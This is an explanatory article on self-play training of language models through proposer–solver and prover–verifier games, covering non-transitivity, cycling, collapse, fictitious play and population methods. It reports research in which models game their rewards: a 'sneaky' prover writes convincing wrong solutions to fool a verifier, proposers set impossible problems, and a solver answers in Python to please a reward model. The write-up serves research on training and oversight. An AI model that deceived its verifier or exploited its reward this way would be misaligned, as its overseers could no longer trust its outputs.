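# Training language models with self-play games in which no strategy dominates: proposer–solver and prover–verifier games

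## What these training games are and what non-transitive means

In self-play, a model trains with or against itself, an earlier copy of itself, or a second model that learns alongside it. With large language models, self-play usually takes one of two forms. In a proposer–solver game, one role writes problems and the other tries to solve them. In a prover–verifier game, one role gives an answer with a justification, and the other judges whether the answer is correct. Developers use proposer–solver games mainly to get training problems without paying people to write them, and prover–verifier games mainly to get answers that a weaker model or a person can check.

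In both forms, training against an opponent makes a model better at beating that opponent. This leads to general improvement only if beating the newest opponent also means beating the older ones. Games in which it does not are called non-transitive. In rock–paper–scissors, for example, every throw loses to another, so a player who always switches to whatever beats the last throw cycles through the same three throws forever.

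### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its weights set the probability of each possible next token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, some procedure gives the answer a number called the reward, and an update to the weights makes the tokens of high-reward answers more likely. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a one-step problem, in which the model gives one answer to one question and receives one reward.

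A raw reward is hard to interpret, because an average of 0.5 is poor on easy sums and excellent on olympiad problems. The older algorithm PPO therefore trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many self-play systems now use. The model answers the same prompt several times, and GRPO scores each answer against the others in its group:

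$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model tries a problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Rare successes get the largest advantages, such as +3.87 for one right answer in sixteen. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that these low-variance prompts can be the hardest ones. When all the attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A solver therefore learns only from problems that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so its progress depends heavily on which problems the proposer writes.

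### One round of each game

Chen and colleagues tell their proposer only to write a three-digit arithmetic problem and not solve it. At the start of training it wrote 563 + 247 − 189. The solver answers each problem four times. There is no answer key, so the most common answer is treated as correct. Attempts that match it earn 1 and the others earn 0. If three attempts give 621 and one gives 611, the three earn 1 and the other earns 0. The proposer also earns 1. It would have earned 0 if all four answers had been the same (too easy) or all four had been different (too hard).

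This self-consistency reward is based on agreement with the model's own other answers, with no outside check. An example from the same training run shows the weakness. By step 20 the proposer was writing 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, and in one sampled answer the solver dropped the fractional part of 384 ÷ 104 and gave 235 instead of about 235.7. If most attempts make that mistake, the majority vote rewards it.

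A grounded reward uses an outside check instead. In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes a short Python program and an input for it, and an interpreter runs the program and records the output. A filter called a data gate admits the problem to the training pool only if the program runs and gives the same output twice. The solver has to predict that output, and in the grounded version it earns 1 for each correct prediction. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the solve rate (the share of attempts that succeed), so it gains when the solver fails. A single network plays both roles, as in the arithmetic game, and the roles differ only in their prompt and reward. The same is true in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026).

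*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the prover–verifier game. In one of its tasks, the prover sends the verifier a message about an image, and the verifier answers yes or no to whether the image contains a blue plus sign. The verifier is rewarded for a correct answer, while the prover is rewarded for a yes even when it is wrong. After training, the prover sends the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier accepts them. If the image has no plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier rejects them.

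Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to grade-school mathematics. In each round, the verifier, a much smaller model than the prover, first learns to tell correct from incorrect solutions using samples from earlier provers. The prover then trains against it under one of two instructions. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convince it. For example, if a baker with 24 rolls sells half of them and then four more, the helpful prover should write 24 − 12 − 4 = 8, while a sneaky one might write 24 − 12 + 4 = 16 in the same confident layout. An answer key determines which solutions are correct, so the prover's reward depends partly on ground truth and partly on persuading the verifier.

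### Where the games come from

Programs learned checkers, backgammon and Go by playing against themselves, with both players doing the same job. Asymmetric self-play, in which the players have different jobs, goes back to *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017). In that paper, "Alice" sets a task by carrying it out, such as walking through a maze and flipping a light switch, and "Bob" must then undo what she did or repeat it. Bob loses reward for every step he takes, and Alice gains when Bob needs longer than she did, so she does best by finding the simplest tasks that Bob cannot yet do. The experiments used grid mazes, simulated control tasks and the video game StarCraft. Chen and colleagues, who apply the idea to language models, credit a 2021 OpenAI project with extending it to robotic manipulation. Absolute Zero, a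 2025 system by Zhao and colleagues, established the approach for coding problems that an interpreter can check. Prover–verifier games come separately from complexity theory, where an interactive proof is a dialogue between a powerful, untrusted prover and a limited, trusted verifier. Work on self-improving models has since grown quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 onwards, 74% of which appeared in 2026.

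### Payoffs and equilibria

Game theorists describe a two-player game by listing each player's strategies and the payoff each player gets from every pair of strategies. A trained model's strategy is all of its behaviour in a given role.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Every other game is general-sum, and its players may share some interests. A game is symmetric if both players choose from the same strategies and swapping roles swaps their payoffs; otherwise it is asymmetric. All the training games above are asymmetric, but their players' interests conflict to different degrees. In the fully grounded Python game, the solver's expected reward on a fresh problem is s and the proposer's is 1 − s. Their sum is constant, so the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. The arithmetic game is general-sum because both players can earn some reward from a problem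 of medium difficulty. In the blue-plus game, the players' interests align when the image contains a plus and conflict when it does not.

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing alone. The equilibrium is pure if each player uses a single strategy, and mixed if a player randomises. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy first, knowing that the follower will then choose a best response. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2017) uses a textbook example that shows the difference. Two people who want to spend the evening together choose between the opera and the cinema. They score 3 and 2 if both go to the opera, 2 and 3 if both go to the cinema, and nothing if they go to different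 places. Going to the opera together and going to the cinema together are both Nash equilibria. If the first person can commit, they will choose the opera and the second will follow, so only the opera remains. Kirchner and colleagues model their game with the verifier as leader, which matters because the order of play determines which prover–verifier games have good equilibria.

### Games that one rating cannot describe

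The table gives the rock–paper–scissors payoffs for the player who chooses the row. The player who chooses the column gets the same number with the opposite sign.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Every row adds up to zero, so no throw is better than another on average. The only Nash equilibrium is to play each throw a third of the time.

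Compare a game in which skill is a single number. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if the payoff of v against w is a difference of ratings, f(v) − f(w). The Elo system in chess is a close relative, which passes the difference through an S-shaped curve to get a probability of winning:

$$P(v \text{ beats } w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(f(v) - f(w))}}$$

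If A beats B three times in four and B beats C three times in four, this formula implies that A beats C nine times in ten. Self-play suits a transitive game like this because any player that beats the current one also beats all its predecessors. No ratings can reproduce the table above, because paper would need a higher rating than rock, rock than scissors, and scissors than paper. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they remark that few games are purely one or the other. For most games, it is therefore more useful to ask how large the cyclic part is than whether the game is transitive.

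Non-transitivity does not need hidden moves or bluffing. Poddiakov (2018), in *Intransitive Machines*, describes four dice designed by the statistician Bradley Efron (mathematicians use "intransitive" and "non-transitive" for such dice interchangeably):

- blue: 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0
- yellow: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3
- red: 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2
- green: 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1

In one set of four dice, blue rolls higher than yellow two times in three, and yellow does the same against red, red against green, and green against blue. Red loses to yellow this often even though it has the highest average face, 3.33. This relation is called non-transitive, and it can also occur between language models. Accuracy on a fixed test always ranks the models, but if we compare them in pairs by which one wins on more problems, model A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

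### When the two roles differ

A proposer cannot play against another proposer, so the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" has no direct meaning in these games. The idea can be adapted to them in two ways.

One is that best responses can form a cycle. If a solver can stay good at only one subject and specialises in algebra, the proposer's best response is to set geometry problems. The solver then switches to geometry, and the proposer goes back to algebra. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) shows that players who take turns best-responding always end up repeating some sequence of moves. If the sequence contains only one strategy per player, play has settled at a pure Nash equilibrium. Otherwise it is a cycle. With random payoffs and ten strategies per player, the paper's formulas give an expected 0.0001 pure equilibria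 when the game is zero-sum and about five when the players' payoffs are identical. Payoffs in real problem-setting are not random, but the contrast shows how much the chance of settling depends on whether the two players' rewards conflict.

The other way is to compare whole agents that play both roles. Tuyls and colleagues describe the standard construction, in which chance assigns the roles, as when chess players draw for White and Black, and a strategy is a plan for both roles. This fits systems in which one network is both proposer and solver. Suppose each of four agents sets problems in one subject and solves problems in one subject. An agent wins if it solves its opponent's problem and its opponent fails to solve the agent's.

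| Agent | Sets | Solves | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | algebra | algebra | 2 |
| 2 | algebra | geometry | 3 |
| 3 | geometry | geometry | 4 |
| 4 | geometry | algebra | 1 |

The result is a cycle, as with Efron's dice. An agent that solves both subjects never loses, and adding such a solver also stops the players from cycling through best responses to each other.

That fifth agent is the central issue for proposer–solver training. Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in a simple enough environment, a Bob who knows the quickest route between any two states is optimal against every possible Alice. Likewise, no proposer could beat a solver that answered every question correctly. Real models fall well short of this, and as a model gets better at one kind of problem, it may get worse at another through limited capacity or forgetting, which would make the game non-transitive again. How non-transitive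 proposer–solver games really are is an open question. The established theory does not settle it, because Balduzzi and colleagues leave out setter–solver games as much harder to analyse.

### Cycling, drift and collapse

Papers on self-play often write "instability" for three different failures, which call for different remedies.

Cycling is a return to earlier strategies or question types without lasting progress. Tuyls and colleagues show it in a standard model of rock–paper–scissors, where a throw becomes more common when it scores above average. The population circles around an equal mix of the three throws but never settles on it. In a training run, the sign of cycling would be an old opponent that starts beating the current model again.

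Drift occurs when training moves steadily away from the task the designers care about while the game's own score still looks good. Pu and colleagues measured it as the gap between a solver's self-consistency reward and its true accuracy. When they let through 5% of the programs that should have failed the data gate, the gap on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out problems still looked normal.

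Collapse is a degenerate state from which training no longer recovers. With the gate removed altogether, the same solver came to give one answer on every attempt, right or wrong. Because its answers agreed perfectly, all rewards in a group were equal, and the GRPO formula therefore produced no learning signal. Accuracy fell from 14% before training to below 1%. Drift had led to collapse without a cycle. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports another route to collapse. Under one training objective, the solver became nearly deterministic, so solve rates piled up at 0 and 1. Problems at either extreme gave the proposer no reward, so it had no signal left.

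The looser usage is as old as the method. Sukhbaatar and colleagues answered a charge that their scheme was "inherently unstable" by arguing that the analysis behind it assumed a sudden jump in Bob's behaviour, which is unlikely in practice. *DARC* (2026) describes a "structural instability" in which each improvement in the solver changes what the proposer should aim for, so the proposer's last update may have been in the wrong direction. Its evidence is a rerun of R-Zero, a 2025 proposer–solver system, in which accuracy rose and fell irregularly across successive solvers and question sets. Cycling could produce that pattern, but so could question sets of uneven difficulty. To tell which was responsible, one would have to check whether the later proposers had returned to earlier kinds of question.

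## Why self-play cycles when no strategy dominates

Self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. This holds in transitive games, and Balduzzi and colleagues point out that the choice of opponent in these games does not matter in principle, because the same agent is best against everyone. Recent opponents still help in practice, because an agent already beats much weaker ones in nearly every game, so small changes to its weights barely affect the result and it learns little. In nontransitive games, what an agent learns depends on whom it plays.

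### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues show the assumption failing in the disc game. Each agent is a point in a round disc, and agent v's payoff against agent w is

$$\phi(v,w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$$

This equals the product of the two agents' distances from the centre, times the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. An agent therefore beats every agent in the half of the disc anticlockwise from it and loses to those in the other half. The best response to an agent on the rim is the rim point a quarter-turn clockwise from it.

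If the rim is a clock face and self-play starts at 3 o'clock, the best response is at 6 o'clock, then 9, then 12, then 3 again, so four wins in a row return training to where it started. Each agent beats the one before it by the largest margin the game allows, yet the agent at 12 o'clock loses to the original one at 3 o'clock by the same margin. An agent at the centre ties with every other agent and is the game's Nash equilibrium, but this process never reaches it, because the best response to an agent on the rim is always one that beats it.

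### Splitting a game into a ranking and a cycle

To separate the transitive and cyclic parts of a game, Balduzzi and colleagues give each agent a rating f(v), its average payoff against the whole population, and write

$$\phi(v,w) = \big[f(v) - f(w)\big] + c(v,w)$$

The bracketed term is the transitive part. The remainder c is the cyclic part, and it averages to zero for every agent, so a gain against one opponent always comes with a loss against another.

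Suppose checkpoint A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 60%. Subtracting one half from each win rate gives payoffs of 0.4 for A against B, 0.4 for B against C and −0.1 for A against C. Averaging each checkpoint's payoffs, including zero against itself, gives ratings of 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C. The difference in ratings accounts for only 0.1 of A's 0.4 advantage over B, and the other 0.3 is cyclic. An agent that always learns to beat the latest opponent moves from C to B to A and then back to C, the lowest-rated of the three.

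If the cyclic part were 0.15 instead of 0.3, A would beat B 75% of the time, B would beat C 75% of the time, and A would beat C 55% of the time. There is no cycle, but after two large improvements A wins only slightly more than half its games against C. The Elo formula would have predicted 90%. A cyclic part can therefore cancel much of the progress in a training run even if no old opponent starts to win again.

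These ratings depend on which agents are in the population. If we add a second copy of scissors to rock–paper–scissors, rock's average payoff rises from 0 to one quarter and paper's falls to minus one quarter, even though the strategies themselves haven't changed. Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle that the sample only partly covers. For example, rock looks dominated by paper if the sample leaves out scissors.

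### Small steps instead of best responses

A neural network does not jump to a best response. It takes small steps along a gradient, the direction in which its payoff rises fastest. Small steps can cycle too, and the simplest case has two players and one number each. One player chooses x to make the product xy small, and the other chooses y to make it large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players take steps of 0.1 at the same time, their updates are

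$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.1\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.1\,x_t$$

From (1, 0) the players move to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). Squaring and adding the two updates cancels the cross terms and leaves

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = 1.01\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √1.01, about 0.5%, at every step. After 100 steps it is about 1.64 times its starting value, and the players have gone round the equilibrium about one and a half times. The distance grows because each step follows a tangent to the circle around the equilibrium, so it ends slightly outside that circle. Smaller steps reduce this error but do not remove it. Taking 1,000 steps of 0.01 covers the same number of laps and ends at 1.05 times the starting distance. Gradient self-play in the disc game follows the same two equations, with v₁ in place of y and v₂ in place of x, until it reaches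 the rim.

Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, use this game as a simple model of image generators trained against a network that learns to detect their fakes, and compare several ways of taking the steps.

In alternating play, the second player responds to the first player's new position, so the second update uses $x_{t+1}$ instead of $x_t$. The quantity x² + y² − 0.1xy then stays constant, so the players move around a nearly circular ellipse. Starting from (1, 0), their distance from the equilibrium stays between 0.97 and 1.03, so they neither converge to it nor spiral away.

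Averaging all the positions so far helps only if the path stays bounded. Under alternating steps, the average is within about 0.02 of the equilibrium after 1,000 steps. Under simultaneous steps, the average is about 0.26 from the equilibrium after 100 steps but 1.4 away after 1,000, because the path spirals outward too quickly for averaging to offset.

Gidel and colleagues' other remedy, extrapolation, makes the current position itself converge. Each player takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and then applies that gradient from the original position. This turns the step slightly inwards. With a step size of 0.1, the distance to the equilibrium falls to 0.61 of its starting value after 100 steps.

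When strategies are probabilities, as in rock–paper–scissors, the path cannot spiral out forever. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) recounts earlier proofs that gradient play with a fixed step size moves away from a fully mixed equilibrium and towards the boundary, where players abandon some strategies. The average of the strategies played can still approach equilibrium. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves that if some equilibrium uses every strategy and the players update in turn, the error of this average shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps. The paper's numerical worst-case analysis suggests that when players update simultaneously, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many steps instead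 of twice as many.

These results assume that payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, but a network's payoff is not linear in its weights. Gidel and colleagues note that games between networks may have no pure equilibrium. Averaging two networks' weights does not average their behaviour, so the nearest counterpart of an averaged strategy is to save many checkpoints and pick one at random for each game.

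### Answering the opponent's whole history

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each rock–paper–scissors player chooses the best response to the frequencies of all the opponent's past throws, rather than to the last throw alone.

Suppose both players start with rock, then always play the best response to the other's past throws, keeping their current throw if there is a tie. After one rock, paper is best. After three papers, paper outnumbers rock by enough that scissors is best, and after six scissors, rock is best again. Each later run is three throws longer than the one before: nine rocks, twelve papers, fifteen scissors. The runs lengthen because each throw starts further behind the most-played one, and over time the frequencies even out.

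| Throws by each player | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 46 | 21.7% | 32.6% | 45.7% |
| 1,306 | 31.1% | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| 134,551 | 33.1% | 33.3% | 33.6% |

The frequencies approach the equilibrium of one third each, but the play never settles. The last row of the table comes at the end of a run of 897 scissors. An opponent who watched the current run could win every throw, even though knowing only the overall frequencies would gain them almost nothing. Similarly, if a training run worked this way, its checkpoints might be hard to beat as a collection while the final one, which developers usually keep, was easy to beat.

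Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Researchers measure the distance from equilibrium by the duality gap, the total amount the two players could gain by best-responding to each other's frequencies. In rock–paper–scissors, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t throws, so a hundredfold increase in play brings the frequencies ten times closer to equilibrium, as the last two rows of the table show. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap shrinks at least this fast in every zero-sum game. Wang (2025) disproved this in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* with a game of ten strategies per player in which the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$, even though no ties occur after the first move.

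Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed that fictitious play can be arbitrarily slow. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they build a game with (k+1)² − 5 strategies per player in which the gap shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$. The construction starts from rock–paper–scissors and adds strategies that repeatedly send play back through long stretches it has already covered. With 20 strategies, halving the gap takes 16 times as much play, and with 76 it takes 256 times as much. These games are designed to make convergence slow, so they do not predict how slow a typical game will be, but they rule out any general guarantee that training against the whole history will work in reasonable time.

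### Why self-play works in chess and Go

Self-play produced superhuman Go programs even though Go contains cycles. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose an explanation in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They hypothesise that games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top when their strategies are stacked by skill and the width at each height shows how much cycling there is among strategies of similar skill. Both ends are narrow because there are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone. The shape is widest in the middle, where many styles counter one another.

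Their theorem about the middle applies to n-bit communicative games, in which each player can send the other n bits of information through their moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. They prove that for any table of wins, draws and losses among 2ⁿ players, such a game has strategies that reproduce it exactly. Each strategy encodes an identity number in its opening moves, reads the opponent's number, looks up the result of that pairing in the table, and plays to produce it. Since the table can be one long cycle, the game contains a cycle of at least 2ⁿ strategies. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for a cycle of 47 strategies. In Go, each player can send about 1,000 bits by placing stones in a chosen order on their own half of the board, which gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

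No sensible player would use these strategies, and the theorem does not show that the top of the stack is narrow. It also implies little about a single proposer–solver round, because the proposer can send plenty of information in a problem, but the solver's only message is the answer that decides the result.

The evidence for the full shape is experimental. For eight small board games, including Connect Four, noughts and crosses, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, Czarnecki and colleagues assembled roughly 1,000 agents per game. Most were search programs of varying depth, and some were designed to lose. For the ninth game, StarCraft II, they used 900 agents from AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system. In each game, they found the equilibrium mixture over all the agents, set aside the agents in that mixture as the strongest cluster, and repeated this with the rest. In all nine games, the clusters were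 largest at intermediate skill levels. The disc game and Blotto, a game about dividing coins between battlefields, did not have this shape. In Blotto, the clusters kept growing with skill because a strong player has to mix over more and more ways of arranging the same coins.

The choice of agents affects this picture. The researchers say their StarCraft result describes the agents AlphaStar happened to produce more than it describes StarCraft. Human games are therefore a useful check. *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess) and also found a spinning top, with most of the cycling among players with mid-range ratings. It found cycles among the checkpoints of a self-play run as well.

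If the hypothesis is right, the number of past opponents a learner needs depends on its skill. Czarnecki and colleagues prove this for an idealised game made of layers, in which every strategy beats all strategies in lower layers and cycles occur only within a layer. If each new agent must beat every member of the training population, it cannot come from a lower layer than the best of them. If the population is also at least as large as that layer, new agents can stay in the layer only for a limited time before one must come from a higher layer. The required population is therefore largest at middle skill levels, where the layers are largest, and shrinks towards the top.

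Experiments on the sampled games tested the effect of population size. Training started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest agent with the weakest one that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, training reached the best strategy in almost every game. No population size was enough in the disc game, while a single opponent was enough in a pure Elo game.

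Self-play against the latest opponent can succeed when training skips much of the wide middle range of skill, where many strategies beat one another in cycles. Search helps by making an agent stronger from the outset, and imitating human play helps by starting it at a higher level. Pretraining on human text might do the same for a language model. But nobody can measure how wide the middle range is in a real game without exploring the whole game, and mathematics problems or debates may not be structured like board games, so only experiments can show how wide it is for language models.

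### Training against a population

If a single opponent is not enough, the obvious alternative is to keep many and decide how often to play each. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a general method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for an agent's strategy, and an "oracle" is any procedure that finds a good response. The method runs as follows:

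1. Give each player one starting policy, such as random play.
2. Play every policy against every opposing policy and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game and compute a mixture over each player's policies, for instance its Nash equilibrium.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the collection, fill in the missing entries of the table, and return to step 3.

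The older methods differ in the mixture they use in step 3. If the mixture puts all its weight on the latest policy, PSRO becomes the plain loop of best responses. If it weights every past policy equally, PSRO becomes fictitious play. With Nash weights and exact best responses, PSRO becomes the double oracle algorithm, which always reaches an equilibrium in a finite zero-sum game.

In rock–paper–scissors, a double oracle that starts with rock adds paper. The equilibrium of the game with only rock and paper is to play paper, so the algorithm adds scissors. The equilibrium is now to play each with probability one third, and the algorithm stops because no strategy beats that mixture. Lanctot and colleagues note that the algorithm has to add every strategy in this game. They have evidence that many larger games need far fewer than all their strategies, but in the worst case the algorithm still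 adds every one.

With two players and K policies each, the payoff table has K² entries, and each entry takes many games to estimate. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the part of the method that uses the most computation. Language models would need even more, because each game may involve long written answers.

Self-play can also reach an equilibrium without finding the strongest agents. In the disc game, some mixture of any three agents that form a rock–paper–scissors cycle is already an equilibrium, so PSRO with Nash weights stops there, even if stronger versions of the same three agents exist further out. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore train each agent only against opponents it already beats or ties. Training agents to fix their weaknesses shrinks the population's range, though it seems more natural. If rock trains to stop losing to paper, it becomes more like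 scissors, and soon all three agents resemble one another.

The researchers compared the methods on Blotto with ten coins and three battlefields. Training on strengths did best at every computing budget, and self-play, represented only by its final agent, did worst. When the researchers instead used a mixture of all the agents self-play had produced, it slightly outperformed PSRO with either Nash or equal weights. On a related game with smooth payoffs, the mixture still came last, but by a smaller margin. Much of the benefit of a population may therefore come from keeping old agents.

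Li and colleagues tested PSRO on xiangqi, a full-sized game, by combining it with tree search. They then trained a new opponent to beat the finished system. This opponent won 8.41% of its games, compared with 25.53% against an AlphaZero-style system, which trains only against its latest version. Of the eleven leading game-playing systems whose choice of opponents they list, five use only the latest version. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, used the latest version for 80% of its games and a random earlier one for the rest.

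AlphaStar used league training, which loosely resembles PSRO but never computes an equilibrium. Its main agents play against themselves and against frozen copies of earlier agents, with more games against those that still beat them. The league also trains exploiters, which do not need to play well in general. Some look for weaknesses in the current main agents, and others look for weaknesses in the league as a whole. The system regularly adds frozen copies of all these agents to the league, so a main agent loses games if it fails to fix a weakness or later forgets the fix. Czarnecki and colleagues interpret the exploiters as a way to cover the wide part of the spinning top. They also warn that an exploiter can succeed with a very weak strategy, and that there are a great many weak strategies.

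### What holds only for zero-sum games

Robinson's theorem and the results on averaged play apply to two-player zero-sum games. A player's regret is the difference between what the player earned and what the best single strategy would have earned in hindsight. Lazarsfeld and colleagues explain that in a zero-sum game, the two players' regrets per round add up to the duality gap of their average strategies, so if regret per round goes to zero, those averages must approach equilibrium. This identity fails when the payoffs do not sum to zero. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts the standard counterexample, a general-sum variant of rock–paper–scissors that Lloyd Shapley found in 1964, in which fictitious play never converges to a Nash equilibrium. Fictitious play does converge in some general-sum games, such as those in which the players' payoffs are identical.

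PSRO has different problems in general-sum games. A double oracle can still end at an equilibrium if the game is finite, but no known algorithm can efficiently compute the equilibrium in step 3 for every such game. There may also be several equilibria with different payoffs, and Lanctot and colleagues warn that new policies will overfit to whichever one the solver picks. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that PSRO's theoretical guarantees do not extend beyond two-player zero-sum games. As one response, *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) aims for a correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a recommended strategy based on a shared random signal and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation.

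Different roles are a smaller obstacle than different interests, because agents that play both roles face each other in a symmetric game. In the fully grounded Python game, let an agent consist of a proposer p and a solver q, and let s(p, q) be q's solve rate on p's problems. Up to a constant factor, the first agent's advantage over a second agent (p′, q′) is

$$\phi = s(p', q) - s(p, q')$$

In a proposer–solver game, one agent's score against another can be defined as how often it solves the other's problems, minus how often the other solves its problems. Swapping the agents reverses the sign of the score, so the game is symmetric and zero-sum, and Balduzzi and colleagues' method of splitting such games into transitive and cyclic parts applies to it.

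The split can be seen in a table of solve rates with a row for every proposer and a column for every solver. The rates vary partly because some solvers are better overall and partly because some proposers set harder problems overall. An agent's rating is the sum of its solver's strength and its proposer's difficulty, each measured against the average. The remaining variation, such as a solver failing on one proposer's geometry but doing well on everything else, is the cyclic part. In the earlier example of four agents that set and solve algebra or geometry, every solver succeeds on half of the proposers and every proposer defeats half of the solvers, so all the ratings are equal and the game is entirely cyclic.

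All of this depends on the two rewards having a constant sum. The arithmetic game is general-sum, so neither the split nor Robinson's theorem applies to it, even though swapping roles still gives a symmetric game.

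## What the proposer–solver reward asks each player to do

One proposer–solver game that does meet the zero-sum condition comes from Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*. The proposer writes a request q, the solver writes a response a, and a separate reward model gives the response a score R(q, a). The solver tries to raise the expected score and the proposer tries to lower it:

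$$\min_{\text{proposer}}\ \max_{\text{solver}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R(q,a)]$$

In each round, the solver answers every request several times. The proposer's reward for a request is the negative of the average score of those answers, so training favours requests on which the solver scores lower than it does on the rest of the batch.

Training a separate adversary would require memory for a second model, and Kuba and colleagues say that adversarial training is notoriously unstable. They argue that self-play avoids both problems because it is effective at solving competitive games in which the players share an action space. The proposer and solver both write tokens, so one model can play both roles under different prompts.

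Using one model for both roles saves memory, but a shared action space doesn't make a game safe for self-play. Rock–paper–scissors players choose from the same three throws, and self-play still cycles. The proposer–solver game also differs from chess and Go, where both players have the same job, because the proposer writes the problem that the solver has to solve.

### Impossible problems

The surest way to make a solver fail is to set a problem that nobody can solve. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe this failure in maze navigation. An adversary that places the walls to minimise the agent's reward has an incentive to wall off the goal completely. They also give a small payoff table to show that judging agents by their worst case can select a useless one:

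| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 0 | 0 |
| **Policy B** | 100 | −1 |

Policy A has the better worst case (0 rather than −1), so the minimax rule selects it, even though it scores 100 points lower in one environment and only 1 point higher in the other.

Impossible problems also stop a language model trained with GRPO from learning, because every attempt earns the same reward. A data gate that only runs the code does not filter out such problems. A program that scrambles its input through thousands of rounds of arithmetic runs without error and gives the same output every time, but a solver has almost no chance of predicting that output by reasoning.

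Kuba and colleagues' sample requests move in this direction. After 500 iterations, the proposer generates a question about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in their approach to student projects. After 1,000, it generates a request for a submarine that can dive to 100 metres on one 12-litre scuba tank, and after 1,500, a request for a new programming language that combines Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters. Three samples are weak evidence of a trend, but they are what one would expect from a proposer that gains when the solver fails.

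Kuba and colleagues restrain the proposer with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its original probabilities. They say this keeps the proposer from writing meaningless text. Some runs still degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense", and the solver could cause this too. With one reward model, it learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not that helped. They therefore had the original model rate the quality of each exchange and added the rating to both players' rewards. If V is the average score on a request and Q is the average quality rating, the solver now receives V + Q on average and the proposer receives −V + Q. The sum is 2Q, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and both players gain from clear requests with good answers. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

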